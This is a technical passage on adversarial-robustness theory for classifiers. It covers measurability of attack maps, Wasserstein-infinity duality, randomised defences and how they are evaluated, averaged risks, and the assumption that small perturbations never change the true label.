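Pydi and Jog report that neglecting such questions has led to incorrect proofs and insufficient assumptions in some theoretical papers. Other papers openly set the problem aside. For example, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) notes that the worst-case loss of a Borel classifier may not be Borel, and gives an informal argument for the equivalence it needs.

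The problem does not arise for ordinary neural networks on real-valued inputs. If the class scores vary continuously with the input, the set where the network's answer is not $y$ is a countable union of closed, bounded sets. Enlarging each of these sets by $\varepsilon$ in every direction gives another closed, bounded set, so the expansion is also a countable union of such sets and is therefore Borel. The problem matters for theorems about every possible classifier, such as those on the least adversarial risk any classifier can have.

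Pydi and Jog's general fix is to assign probabilities to more sets. If a set lies between two Borel sets of equal probability, the completed distribution gives it that probability. A set is universally measurable if, under every probability distribution, it lies between two Borel sets of equal probability. The expansion of a Borel set is analytic, that is, a continuous image of a Borel set, and every analytic set is universally measurable. Completing the data distribution therefore gives every expansion of a Borel set a probability, and the function $\varphi$ in step 3 is measurable in the same sense.

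A second repair works in Euclidean space and covers all Lebesgue measurable sets, a larger family that also includes every subset of a Borel set of zero volume. The expansion contains every input closer than $\varepsilon$ to an error and no input whose distance to the error set exceeds $\varepsilon$. Only inputs at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ are uncertain, and these form a shell. From any point of the shell, a short step towards a nearly closest error leads to a small ball that misses the shell. The shell therefore has gaps at every scale, so its volume is zero, and the expansion is Lebesgue measurable whichever of the shell's points it contains.

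This second repair requires the data distribution to have a density, although Pydi and Jog state their theorem for every distribution. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a segment in the plane, and let $S$ be a subset of the segment so irregular that its length is undefined. Place an error at height $\varepsilon$ above each point of $S$. The error set has zero area, so it is Lebesgue measurable. But the inputs with an error within distance $\varepsilon$ are exactly those in $S$, and the probability of $S$ is undefined.

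Measurability is much simpler to handle if the perturbation ball excludes its boundary, and *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) uses open balls for this reason. The expansion is then an open set, and a simple construction replaces the selection theorem. The construction uses a countable list of errors that comes arbitrarily close to every error, and sends each input to the first error on the list that is closer than $\varepsilon$. The inputs sent to a given error form an open ball with the earlier balls removed, which is a Borel set. If the data have a density in Euclidean space, the same rule is also optimal for closed balls, because it can miss only inputs in the shell, which has probability zero.

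### Random attacks and shifted distributions

An attack rule $A$ assigns one altered point to each labelled input, so theorists call it an attack map or a transport map. Some papers describe the adversary differently.

A Markov kernel is a randomised attack. For each input it specifies a probability distribution on the ball, and the attacker draws the altered point from that distribution. Selection theorems are useful here too. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026), for example, applies one to combine the worst distributions on separate balls into a single kernel. Against a fixed classifier, randomness does not raise the maximum, because an average of losses in the ball cannot exceed the largest loss there. (A classifier that itself makes random choices raises different questions.)

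The adversary can also be a shift of the whole data distribution. A coupling of two distributions $\mu$ and $\mu'$ is a way of pairing their points, formally a joint distribution of pairs $(x,x')$ in which $x$ follows $\mu$ and $x'$ follows $\mu'$. The Wasserstein-∞ distance is

$$W_\infty(\mu,\mu')=\inf_{\text{couplings}}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ d(x,x'),$$

where the essential supremum is the largest distance between paired points, ignoring pairs of total probability zero. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) puts this informally: $\mu'$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$ if one can produce $\mu'$ by moving each point of $\mu$ by at most $\varepsilon$. In this notation, the worst case over distributions is equivalent to the average worst-case loss:

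$$\sup_{W_\infty(\mu_y,\mu')\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb E_{x'\sim\mu'}\big[\ell(x',y)\big]=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu_y}\Big[\sup_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\ell(x',y)\Big].$$

There is one such equation for each label, because the adversary may move inputs but not relabel them.

Every attack map is a kernel with no randomness, and every kernel produces a distribution within Wasserstein-∞ distance $\varepsilon$. For any such distribution, take a coupling that moves no point farther than $\varepsilon$. The loss at $x'$ is then at most the worst loss in the ball around its partner $x$. Hence

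$$\text{best map}\ \le\ \text{best kernel}\ \le\ \text{worst distribution}\ \le\ \text{average worst-case loss}.$$

If attack maps can come arbitrarily close to the last quantity, all four are equal.

The set of allowed distributions can still be larger than the set that attack maps can produce. If every input is 0.5 and $\varepsilon=0.05$, an attack map must send all of them to one point, while a kernel can send half to 0.45 and half to 0.55. Splitting the inputs this way does not help the adversary, because sending them all to whichever of the two points gives the higher average error causes at least as much error.

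In the toy example, the inputs with label 1 are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. A worst distribution spreads them from 0.45 to 0.95, and the classifier then errs on the 30% that lie below 0.6. Half of all inputs have label 1, so the overall error rate is again 0.15.

The limit must apply to every move. The ordinary Wasserstein distance of order 1 limits only the average move, so with an average budget of 0.05, the adversary in the toy example could leave most inputs alone and move others by up to 0.23, which would raise the error rate to 0.47. Khim and Loh similarly note that for linear classifiers, when a good robust classifier exists, a bound designed for average budgets is relatively conservative for attacks that limit each move.

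For unusual distances, even the Wasserstein-∞ form can fail. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give an example in the unit square. The data are spread evenly along the left edge, and the loss is 1 on the right edge and 0 elsewhere. They set the distance between a point on the left edge and a point on the right edge to 102 if the points are at the same height, and to 101 plus the difference in height otherwise.

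No point on the left edge can reach the right edge at a cost of 101 or less, so the average worst-case loss at radius 101 is 0. But the adversary can pair points on the two edges with arbitrarily small height changes, which brings the cost arbitrarily close to 101. The Wasserstein-∞ distance is an infimum, so it is exactly 101, and the worst-case expected loss over distributions is therefore 1. Zhang, Yang and Gao prove that the two values cannot differ if the space is complete and separable and the cost is continuous. Both conditions hold for the usual distances between images.

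### The conditions in Pydi and Jog's theorems

Pydi and Jog work in complete, separable metric spaces, such as Euclidean space, and give four sets of conditions. A two-class classifier's decision region is the set of inputs it labels 1. A loss is upper semi-analytic if the points where it exceeds any given threshold form an analytic set, as is true of every Borel loss. A loss is upper semi-continuous if its value at each point is at least as high as any value it approaches near that point.

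| Conditions | Equal to the average worst-case loss | Do they show that an optimal attack map exists? |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss, Borel decision region, universally completed measures | Best attack map, worst distribution | Yes |
| 0-1 loss, Lebesgue measurable decision region in Euclidean space | Worst distribution | No, only that a worst distribution exists |
| Upper semi-analytic loss, universally completed measures | Worst distribution | No, but the proof gives maps as close to optimal as desired |
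| Upper semi-continuous loss, universally completed measures | Best attack map, best kernel, worst distribution | Yes, if closed balls are compact, as in Euclidean space |

For Lebesgue measurable regions, Pydi and Jog use the theory of capacities, which generalise probabilities by dropping the requirement that the values of disjoint sets add up. This theory gives a worst distribution directly, without a map that produces it. If the data have a density, the countable list of errors described above gives an optimal map.

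With a general loss there may be no optimal map, because the worst loss in a ball may not occur at any point. Suppose the loss at $x'$ is $x'$ when $x'<0.6$ and 0 otherwise. An attacker who can move an input at 0.58 by up to $\varepsilon=0.05$ can bring the loss as close to 0.6 as they like, but never to 0.6 itself. The identity still holds, because for any $\delta>0$ some attack has an average loss within $\delta$ of the average worst case.

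Upper semi-continuity rules out this example, because it would require the loss at 0.6 to be at least 0.6. However, Pydi and Jog's proof also assumes that closed balls are compact, which is false in some of the spaces their theorem covers. One such space is the positive whole numbers, with a distance of 1 between any two different numbers. Let the loss at $n$ be $1-1/n$, which is continuous on this space. Every closed ball of radius 1 contains all the numbers, so the supremum of the loss in each ball is 1. No number has a loss of 1, so there is no optimal attack.

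In *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) prove the Wasserstein-∞ identity for every Borel loss on Euclidean space. They need it for surrogate losses, the smoother functions that training algorithms minimise in place of the 0-1 loss. Their near-optimal attack maps are Borel, because any universally measurable map on Euclidean space agrees with some Borel map except on a set of probability zero.

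Continuity gives a stronger result in some related problems. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), the adversary maximises a function that is continuous in both the original and the altered point. A Borel map then sends every input to an optimal altered point, and applying this map to the data gives a distribution that solves the adversary's problem exactly.

Equality with the worst distribution requires less than the existence of an attack map. Zhang, Yang and Gao study adversaries who are penalized for moving inputs, and show that the supremum and expectation can be exchanged in all such problems exactly when two conditions hold. The sets of inputs from which some allowed move exists must have well-defined probabilities, and the adversary must be able to choose randomly among the allowed moves in a measurable way. Ordinary selection theorems give a deterministic choice, which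 is more than the exchange needs. *Repair-Based Duality for Distributionally Robust Optimization via Conditional-Moment Optimal Transport* (2026) uses the exchange principle for a more elaborate problem and derives its version from classical selection theorems.

### Digital images and finite test sets

None of these conditions restricts experiments on digital images. There are only finitely many possible CIFAR-10 images ($256^{3072}$), so every subset is measurable, every attack rule is a measurable function, and some image in each ball attains the supremum over that ball. An optimal attack checks the images in the ball in a fixed order and returns the first error it finds, or the original image if there is none. The same is true if a program stores colour values as floating-point numbers, since a computer can represent only finitely many of those.

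Zhang, Yang and Gao point out that the conditions also hold whenever the data distribution is concentrated on finitely many points, even if the altered inputs can take any real values. A test set is such a distribution, so for any classifier, the highest measured adversarial error that any attack could produce on the test set equals the share of test inputs for which at least one allowed version is misclassified.

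The practical difficulty is finding those errors. In the experiment by Diochnos and colleagues, each 100-bit string has only 166,751 strings within three flips, so a computer can check them all and the attack shortfall is zero. A CIFAR-10 image has up to $10^{3780}$ images within radius 8/255. A computer that had checked a billion billion of them per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{36}$.

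Selection theorems prove that an optimal rule exists but don't give a way to compute it. Practical attacks on neural networks mostly follow the gradient of the loss instead. Khim and Loh note, citing Madry and colleagues, that the loss is often not concave in the perturbation. A gradient attack can therefore stop at a point where no small step increases the loss, even though the ball contains an error elsewhere.

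## Shared perturbations and randomised classifiers

Exchanging the maximum and the average assumes an attacker who chooses a separate perturbation for each input, sees the input's label, and knows exactly which classifier will be used. An attacker who lacks any of these advantages may cause less error than the average worst case. Some researchers instead average the error over random perturbations, which can give a far lower value.

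### One perturbation for every input

Take two equally likely inputs, 0.47 with label 0 and 0.53 with label 1. The classifier switches from 0 to 1 at 0.5, and $\varepsilon=0.05$. Only a shift to the right causes an error on the first input, and only a shift to the left causes one on the second. Both balls contain an error, so the average worst-case error is 1. An attacker who must add the same number to both inputs can fool the classifier on only one of them, so the highest average error is 1/2. In general,

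$$\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E\big[\ell(x+\delta,y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb E\Big[\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

For a linear classifier with two classes, the optimal $\ell_\infty$ attack adds one perturbation to every input labelled $+1$ and the opposite perturbation to every input labelled $-1$. An attacker limited to a single perturbation can use the best one for either class, but that perturbation makes errors on the other class less likely.

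Neural networks can be vulnerable even to a single change shared across images, known as a universal adversarial perturbation. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes an algorithm that finds one by pushing each image towards the classifier's decision boundary, accumulating the changes, and projecting the result back into the ball. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) tested such perturbations on 50,000 photographs from the ImageNet benchmark. For some networks, one perturbation changed the predicted label of more than 90% of the images. For three other types of network, the share was close to 80%.

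This share, the fooling ratio, is a lower bound on the prediction-change risk for the images tested, and therefore on their corrupted-instance risk. A high ratio shows that most of the balls contain an error, but this may be true even when the ratio is low, because the errors may lie in different directions. The shared perturbation is still the right threat to measure if, for example, the attacker can only put a sticker on a camera lens.

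### An attacker who does not see the label

Seeing the label can help an attacker when identical inputs can have different labels. Suppose every input is 0.5, its label is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the attacker can shift the input enough to make the classifier answer either 0 or 1. An attacker who sees the label can always make the classifier answer wrongly, so the error is 1. An attacker who sees only the input does best by always forcing the answer 0, which gives an error of 0.6.

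Most formal definitions let the attacker use the label. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) uses a separate attack map for each label, and *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) lets the adversary move the inputs of each class separately. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) defines an attacker as a function of the input alone, but counts an error whenever the classifier's prediction at some point within reach differs from the label. When labels are noisy, an attacker that sees only the input may be unable to cause all of these errors.

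For two classes, the shortfall has a simple formula. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an input at $x$ has label 1. If both answers are within reach, the attacker who sees the label causes an error with probability 1, and the one who does not causes it with probability $\max(\eta,1-\eta)$. If only one answer is within reach, the attackers do equally well. The difference in risk is therefore

$$\mathbb E\big[\min(\eta(x),1-\eta(x))\,\mathbf 1\{\text{the answer changes in the ball}\}\big].$$

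Without the indicator, this is the lowest possible standard risk, so the shortfall cannot exceed that risk. If the best possible classifier would misclassify 1% of inputs, hiding the label reduces the error the attacker can cause by at most one percentage point. Hiding it has no effect if the input determines the label and the attacker knows the ground truth. Experiments normally give the attack the recorded label, so they measure adversarial risk for an attacker who sees the label.

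### Randomised classifiers

A randomised classifier draws a classifier $h$ from a distribution $\mu$ each time it receives an input. Suppose it draws $h_1$ or $h_2$ with equal probability, the input is 0.5, and $\varepsilon=0.05$. Within the ball, $h_1$ errs only from 0.54 up and $h_2$ only from 0.46 down. An attacker who must commit to an altered input before the draw succeeds half the time. An attacker who sees the draw first always succeeds. The two risks are

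$$\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{hidden}}&=\mathbb E_{x,y}\Big[\sup_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\Pr_{h\sim\mu}\big(h(x')\neq y\big)\Big],\\
R_{\text{seen}}&=\mathbb E_{h\sim\mu}\,\mathbb E_{x,y}\Big[\sup_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\mathbf 1\{h(x')\neq y\}\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

The exchange theorem still applies to $R_{\text{hidden}}$, with the probability of a wrong answer as the loss. But the maximum over perturbations cannot generally be exchanged with the average over classifiers.

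Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, calculate exactly how much hiding the draw helps the defender. For each input, they take the probability of drawing a classifier that errs somewhere in the ball and subtract the highest probability of error at any single point in the ball. They call this difference the matching penny gap, and its average over inputs is $R_{\text{seen}}-R_{\text{hidden}}$. In the example it is $1-1/2=1/2$.

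The gap can be as large as 1. In another example, the input is at the origin, and each classifier is linear with its boundary exactly $\varepsilon$ away in a random direction. Each classifier has one error in the ball, and no two classifiers have the same error. Each classifier therefore has an adversarial risk of 1, while the randomised classifier has a risk of 0 if the adversary can't see which one was drawn.

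### Who moves first

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which half of the inputs are at 0 with label $-1$, a quarter are at $-1$ with label $+1$, and a quarter are at 1 with label $+1$. The attacker can move each input by at most 1. The defender has two classifiers, $f_1$, which outputs $+1$ only for inputs below $-1/2$, and $f_2$, which outputs $+1$ only for inputs above $1/2$.

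The attacker can move every input labelled $+1$ to 0, where both classifiers are wrong about it. An input that starts at 0 must go left to fool $f_1$ and right to fool $f_2$. The resulting risk depends on who knows what:

| Order of moves | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|
| The attacker fixes one move for each input, then the defender picks a classifier | 1/2 |
| The attacker moves inputs at 0 left or right by a coin toss, then the defender picks | 3/4 |
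| The defender picks by a coin toss, and the attacker knows this but not the outcome | 3/4 |
| The defender picks by a coin toss, and the attacker sees the outcome | 1 |

The two middle rows agree because both sides may randomise. Meunier and colleagues prove that, in this case, if the loss is bounded and upper semi-continuous, the lowest risk the defender can guarantee by moving first equals the highest risk the attacker can guarantee by moving first. The attacker needs randomness only when the defender can respond to the attack.

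Without randomisation, it can matter whether the attack or the classifier is chosen first. Pinot and colleagues study two-class problems in which the attacker pays a small penalty for moving inputs. They prove that the best attack designed before the classifier is chosen guarantees strictly less than the attacker can obtain by responding to the classifier. Error measured with an attack designed without access to the classifier can therefore understate the classifier's adversarial risk.

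Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, for two classes, every randomised classifier can be matched by a deterministic one whose risk is at least as low. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier answers $+1$, and let $h^\alpha$ answer $+1$ wherever $p(x)>\alpha$. The randomised risk is at least the average risk of $h^\alpha$ over all thresholds $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so at least one threshold does no worse. In the example, randomising lowers the risk from 1 to 3/4, but a classifier that always answers $-1$ has a risk of only 1/2. Thresholds below 1/2 give a risk of 1 and the others give this constant classifier, so the average risk is 3/4, the same as the randomised risk.

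The result fails for three classes. Suppose three equally likely inputs, each with its own label, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides $1.9\varepsilon$. The balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around any two inputs overlap, but no point lies in all three balls. A deterministic classifier gives only one label at each point, so where two balls overlap it is wrong for at least one of the two inputs. At most one input is therefore safe, and the risk is at least 2/3. A randomised classifier can choose each of the two labels with probability 1/2 in each overlap and answer correctly elsewhere, which gives a risk of 1/2. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, identify three structural conditions that discrete data must meet for randomisation to help, and construct cases where the improvement is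 significant.

### What a test of a randomised defence should report

If the defence makes a fresh, hidden draw for every input and the attacker has one attempt, the test should report an estimate of $R_{\text{hidden}}$. For each test input, the evaluator looks for the single perturbation with the highest probability of error, then averages those probabilities over the inputs. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, use the equivalent expected accuracy. If there are only a few classifiers, the evaluator can calculate this accuracy exactly by adding the probabilities of those that answer correctly. The theorems of Meunier and Gnecco Heredia also concern $R_{\text{hidden}}$, so test results should be compared with them using this quantity.

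Finding the perturbation requires an attack suited to mixtures. Pinot and colleagues trained one classifier to resist attacks and a second on adversarial examples against the first, then chose between them at random. They reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, compared with 42% for a single robust classifier. Their attack followed the gradient of the average loss. In the example with $h_1$ and $h_2$, the two gradients could cancel at 0.5, so such an attack would leave the input there and the measured error would be 0 instead of 1/2.

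Dbouk and Shanbhag instead attacked the classifiers in turn, starting with the most probable, and kept only changes that did not raise the expected accuracy. In their retest, the mixture's accuracy was 61.1% under the gradient attack and 40.7% under the new one. A single robust classifier had 45.7%, so the apparent benefit of randomising had come from a weak attack. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) notes that a second group independently broke the defence. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) shows that existing attacks on mixtures lacked at least one of two desirable properties, and proposes a new attack.

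The case for $R_{\text{seen}}$ is that the attacker may learn the draw. If the attacker can predict the random seed, or the system uses the same known draw for every input, the attacker can choose a perturbation for the classifier in use. $R_{\text{seen}}$ is never below $R_{\text{hidden}}$, so a defence with a low $R_{\text{seen}}$ does well whether or not the draw is secret.

Neither number measures the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the classifier answers an altered input correctly with probability $p$, it answers correctly $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. For $p=1/2$, that is less than 1% after seven attempts. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds can even exceed $R_{\text{seen}}$. If $h_1$ has an error within reach and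 $h_2$ has none, $R_{\text{seen}}$ is 1/2, but an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. Any description of a test should therefore include the number of attempts allowed.

Lucas and colleagues recommend also testing a deterministic version of every randomised defence. They did this for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise, 83% with two alternating noise patterns, and 67% with one fixed pattern. They concluded that most of the robustness came from the deterministic noise removal. The 21-point difference between fresh and fixed noise could reflect a real benefit of hiding the noise from the attacker, or the randomness could have made errors harder to find.

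A defender can also fix several draws in advance and answer by majority vote. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that with enough draws, the resulting deterministic classifier very likely has an adversarial loss close to that of the randomised one.

### Averages over random perturbations

Random noise is easier to generate than an optimal attack. Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, give each labelled input a distribution $\omega_{x,y}$ of perturbations within the ball. They define an averaged adversarial risk, with one random perturbation per input, and an averaged-max adversarial risk, with $n$ independent perturbations:

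$$\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{avg}}&=\Pr\big[h(x+\delta)\neq y\big],\\
A_n&=\Pr\big[h(x+\delta_i)\neq y\ \text{for some } i\le n\big].
\end{aligned}$$

Trying more perturbations cannot lower the chance of finding an error, so $A_n$ never falls as $n$ grows, and $R_{\text{avg}}\le A_n\le R_{\mathrm{CI}}$. Suppose the ball around an input holds 100 equally likely points and the classifier errs at one of them. Then $R_{\text{avg}}$ is 0.01, $A_{100}$ is 0.63, and $R_{\mathrm{CI}}$ is 1. If the errors made up only a millionth of a larger ball, $A_{100}$ would be about 0.0001, while $R_{\mathrm{CI}}$ would still be 1.

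Viallard and colleagues also prove that

$$R_{\mathrm{CI}}-\mathrm{TV}\ \le\ R_{\text{avg}},$$

where TV is the total variation distance between randomly perturbed examples and those from an optimal attack, the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any set. In the example with 100 points, the optimal attack always chooses the one error, which random noise chooses with probability 0.01. The distance is 0.99, so the bound gives 0.01, exactly the averaged risk. However, calculating the distance requires knowing the optimal attack, so the inequality does not let an evaluator avoid the worst-case search. The noise distribution may depend on the input and its label, so an evaluator can bring the two risks closer by concentrating the noise near perturbations that an attack has found.

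They average so that they can use PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error on new data of a weighted vote among many classifiers. They bound the voters' average error, then double that bound to get one for the vote. Doubling is enough because, with two classes, the vote is wrong only where voters with at least half the total weight are wrong. For the averaged-max risk, they average over the voters at each perturbation before taking the worst of the $n$ perturbations. The order is the same as in $R_{\text{hidden}}$, except that the attacker can choose only from $n$ random perturbations.

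Averaged risk is also useful when no one is attacking. Wang and colleagues describe a network that diagnoses disease from scans made noisy by imperfect equipment. A network that withstands every small perturbation on 80% of scans, but often fails under random noise on the rest, could misdiagnose many patients. They would prefer a network that is right under 95% of random perturbations overall, even if it withstands every perturbation on far fewer scans. Such a network could have an averaged risk of 5% and a corrupted-instance risk of 100%, if the ball around every scan contained at least one error.

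## The assumption that small perturbations never change the true label

An optimal attack on unlimited test data measures corrupted-instance risk, while many theorems are about error-region risk. Both risks are computed with the same label if no perturbation within the allowed radius changes the true label.

### Stating the assumption

Diochnos and colleagues call this condition "truth proximity" and describe it as $c(x)=c(x')$ for every $x'$ close to $x$. Mahloujifar and colleagues say that the ground truth must be "robust to small perturbations", and Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, that small perturbations must preserve the labels that $c$ assigns. These phrases leave the radius open and don't say whether a few exceptions matter. An exact version for radius $\varepsilon$ is

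$$\beta(\varepsilon)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\exists x'\in B_\varepsilon(x):\ c(x')\neq c(x)\big]=0.$$

The probability $\beta(\varepsilon)$ is the truth-change rate, and the ground truth is robust at radius $\varepsilon$ if this rate is zero. Suggala and colleagues impose the same requirement on a Bayes optimal classifier and call it a margin condition. The rate depends on the task, the data distribution, the metric and the radius, but not on the classifier under test. It never falls as the radius grows, so the assumption may hold at one radius and fail at a larger one.

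### Why the risks become equal

If $c$ is constant on the ball around an input $x$, then every $x'$ in the ball has $c(x')=c(x)$, so $h(x')\neq c(x')$ exactly when $h(x')\neq c(x)$. The input therefore counts towards both risks or neither. If $\beta(\varepsilon)=0$, $c$ is constant on the ball around almost every input, so $R_{\mathrm{ER}}=R_{\mathrm{CI}}$ for every classifier, however inaccurate.

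If small perturbations never change the true label and the classifier is right about almost every clean input, prediction-change risk agrees with error-region risk and corrupted-instance risk. For those inputs $h(x)=c(x)$, so a changed prediction is a wrong one. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition initial correctness.

If some perturbations do change the true label, the same argument limits the damage. The first two risks can disagree only about inputs for which $c$ is not constant on the ball, so

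$$|R_{\mathrm{ER}}-R_{\mathrm{CI}}|\le\beta(\varepsilon).$$

The earlier examples on the line show that this bound cannot be improved in either direction. The perfect classifier's error-region risk is 0.10 below its corrupted-instance risk. For the classifier that always answers 0 on inputs between 0 and 0.5, the error-region risk is 0.10 above the corrupted-instance risk. The truth-change rate is 0.10 in both cases.

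Corrupted-instance risk is never below prediction-change risk and exceeds it by at most the standard risk. Combining this with the bound gives

$$-\beta(\varepsilon)\ \le\ R_{\mathrm{ER}}-R_{\mathrm{PC}}\ \le\ \beta(\varepsilon)+\Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x)\neq c(x)].$$

The assumption holds in the example if we remove all inputs between 0.44 and 0.56 and spread the data evenly over the remaining length of 0.88. The true label still switches at 0.5, but with $\varepsilon=0.05$ no perturbation can move an input across that point. The classifier that switches at 0.7 still errs between 0.5 and 0.7. Perturbations can produce an error for inputs from 0.56 to 0.75, whichever of the two labels we use, so both risks are $0.19/0.88$.

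| Inputs | $\beta(0.05)$ | Standard | Error-region | Corrupted-instance | Prediction-change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| None between 0.44 and 0.56 | 0 | 0.159 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.114 |

Prediction-change risk is still lower because the classifier misclassifies some unperturbed inputs. It is wrong on inputs from 0.56 to 0.65 and stays wrong throughout their perturbation balls, so no perturbation within those balls changes its answer.

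### How far apart the classes must be

Robust ground truth forces the classes apart. Suppose $x$ and $z$ have different labels and $c$ is constant on the ball around each. In a normed space, where distance is the size of the difference between two vectors, the midpoint $(x+z)/2$ is half as far from each of them as they are from each other. If $\|x-z\|\le 2\varepsilon$, the midpoint lies in both balls and would need both labels. Hence

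$$\|x-z\|>2\varepsilon,$$

apart from inputs of total probability zero.

Nearly the same result holds for digital images. If two images differ by at most 16 steps in every colour value, some third image is within 8 steps of both. Robust ground truth at radius 8/255 therefore requires images of different classes to differ by at least 17 steps in some colour value.

If small perturbations never change the true label, the ground truth has no adversarial risk under either definition. Its error-region risk is always zero, and its corrupted-instance risk is $\beta(\varepsilon)$, which is zero under this assumption. Pydi and Jog note that a classifier can have zero corrupted-instance risk only if the supports of the classes, the regions where their inputs occur, are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart.

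The assumption can fail even when the classes are separated. If the data keep the same gap but the true label switches at 0.46, the classes are still 0.12 apart, but inputs between 0.41 and 0.44 can cross the switch, so $\beta(0.05)=0.03/0.88\approx0.034$. A classifier that switches at 0.5 has a corrupted-instance risk of 0 and would appear perfectly robust in an attack experiment, but its error-region risk is 0.034.

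Separation does guarantee that a classifier with no corrupted-instance risk exists. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) build one in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by giving each point the label of the nearest class. If the classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, an input moved by at most $\varepsilon$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of its own class and more than $\varepsilon$ from every other.

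### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p=0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is a Gaussian variable with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. A single weak feature barely predicts $y$, but if $\eta=3/\sqrt d$, the sign of the weak features' average equals $y$ 99.9% of the time.

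An attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta$ can move the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$ against such an attacker. With $p=0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack.

The theorem has a short proof. Let $a$ be the classifier's clean error rate when the strong feature is misleading, and $b$ its clean error rate when the strong feature is correct, so that $(1-p)a+pb\le\delta$. Take an input with label $y$ and a correct strong feature. After the attack, it has the same distribution as a clean input with label $-y$ and a misleading strong feature. The classifier answers $y$ there only when it would have made a clean error, which happens at rate $a$. By the same reasoning, its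 accuracy is $b$ on attacked inputs whose strong feature is misleading. The total accuracy under attack is

$$pa+(1-p)b\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\big((1-p)a+pb\big)\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The proof works because the attack turns inputs of one class into typical inputs of the other. Suppose the ground truth is the Bayes rule, which gives each point its more probable label. The strong feature contributes 2.9 or −2.9 to the log-odds of $y$, and the weak features add 18 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The attack changes that average to −18. The more probable label therefore changes for over 99% of inputs, and $\beta(2\eta)>0.99$.

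The two definitions therefore rank the classifiers in opposite orders. Under attack, the Bayes rule's accuracy falls from 99.9% to below 1%, while a classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95%. But if the Bayes rule defines the true label, its error-region risk is 0. The strong-feature classifier's risk is then above 99% when $d$ is large, because the attacker can change the true label without changing that classifier's answer.

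Mahloujifar and colleagues use this difference in definitions to explain why the theorem does not contradict concentration bounds, in which a lower standard risk allows a lower adversarial risk. Liu separates "relevant" perturbations, which change the true class, from "irrelevant" ones. In one of Liu's quantum examples, small relevant perturbations swap the two classes, so accuracy under attack is exactly one minus standard accuracy. Whether such perturbations exist depends on the distances between the classes, not on the model.

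If the ground truth $c$ is robust, this kind of conflict cannot arise, because $c$ is perfectly accurate and has no corrupted-instance risk. If $\beta(\varepsilon)$ is small but positive, $c$ has a corrupted-instance risk of $\beta(\varepsilon)$, so giving up accuracy can reduce that risk by at most $\beta(\varepsilon)$.

Only some recent accounts mention such a condition. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says only that robustness reduces accuracy on some distributions. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the trade-off as a fundamental limit, saying that perfect robustness to all admissible perturbations is incompatible with high accuracy. Unless the classifier or the training data is restricted, that conclusion holds only if some admissible perturbations change the right answer. This can easily happen in text, where replacing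 one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### What remains when the assumption holds

A perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist even if a training method cannot produce it. Suppose 30% of inputs are at $(-3,0)$ and 30% at $(3,0)$, all with label 0, and the other 40% are at $(0,1)$ with label 1. The classes are 3.16 apart in $\ell_2$ distance, so when $\varepsilon=1$, labelling each point by its nearest class gives no errors, with or without an attack.

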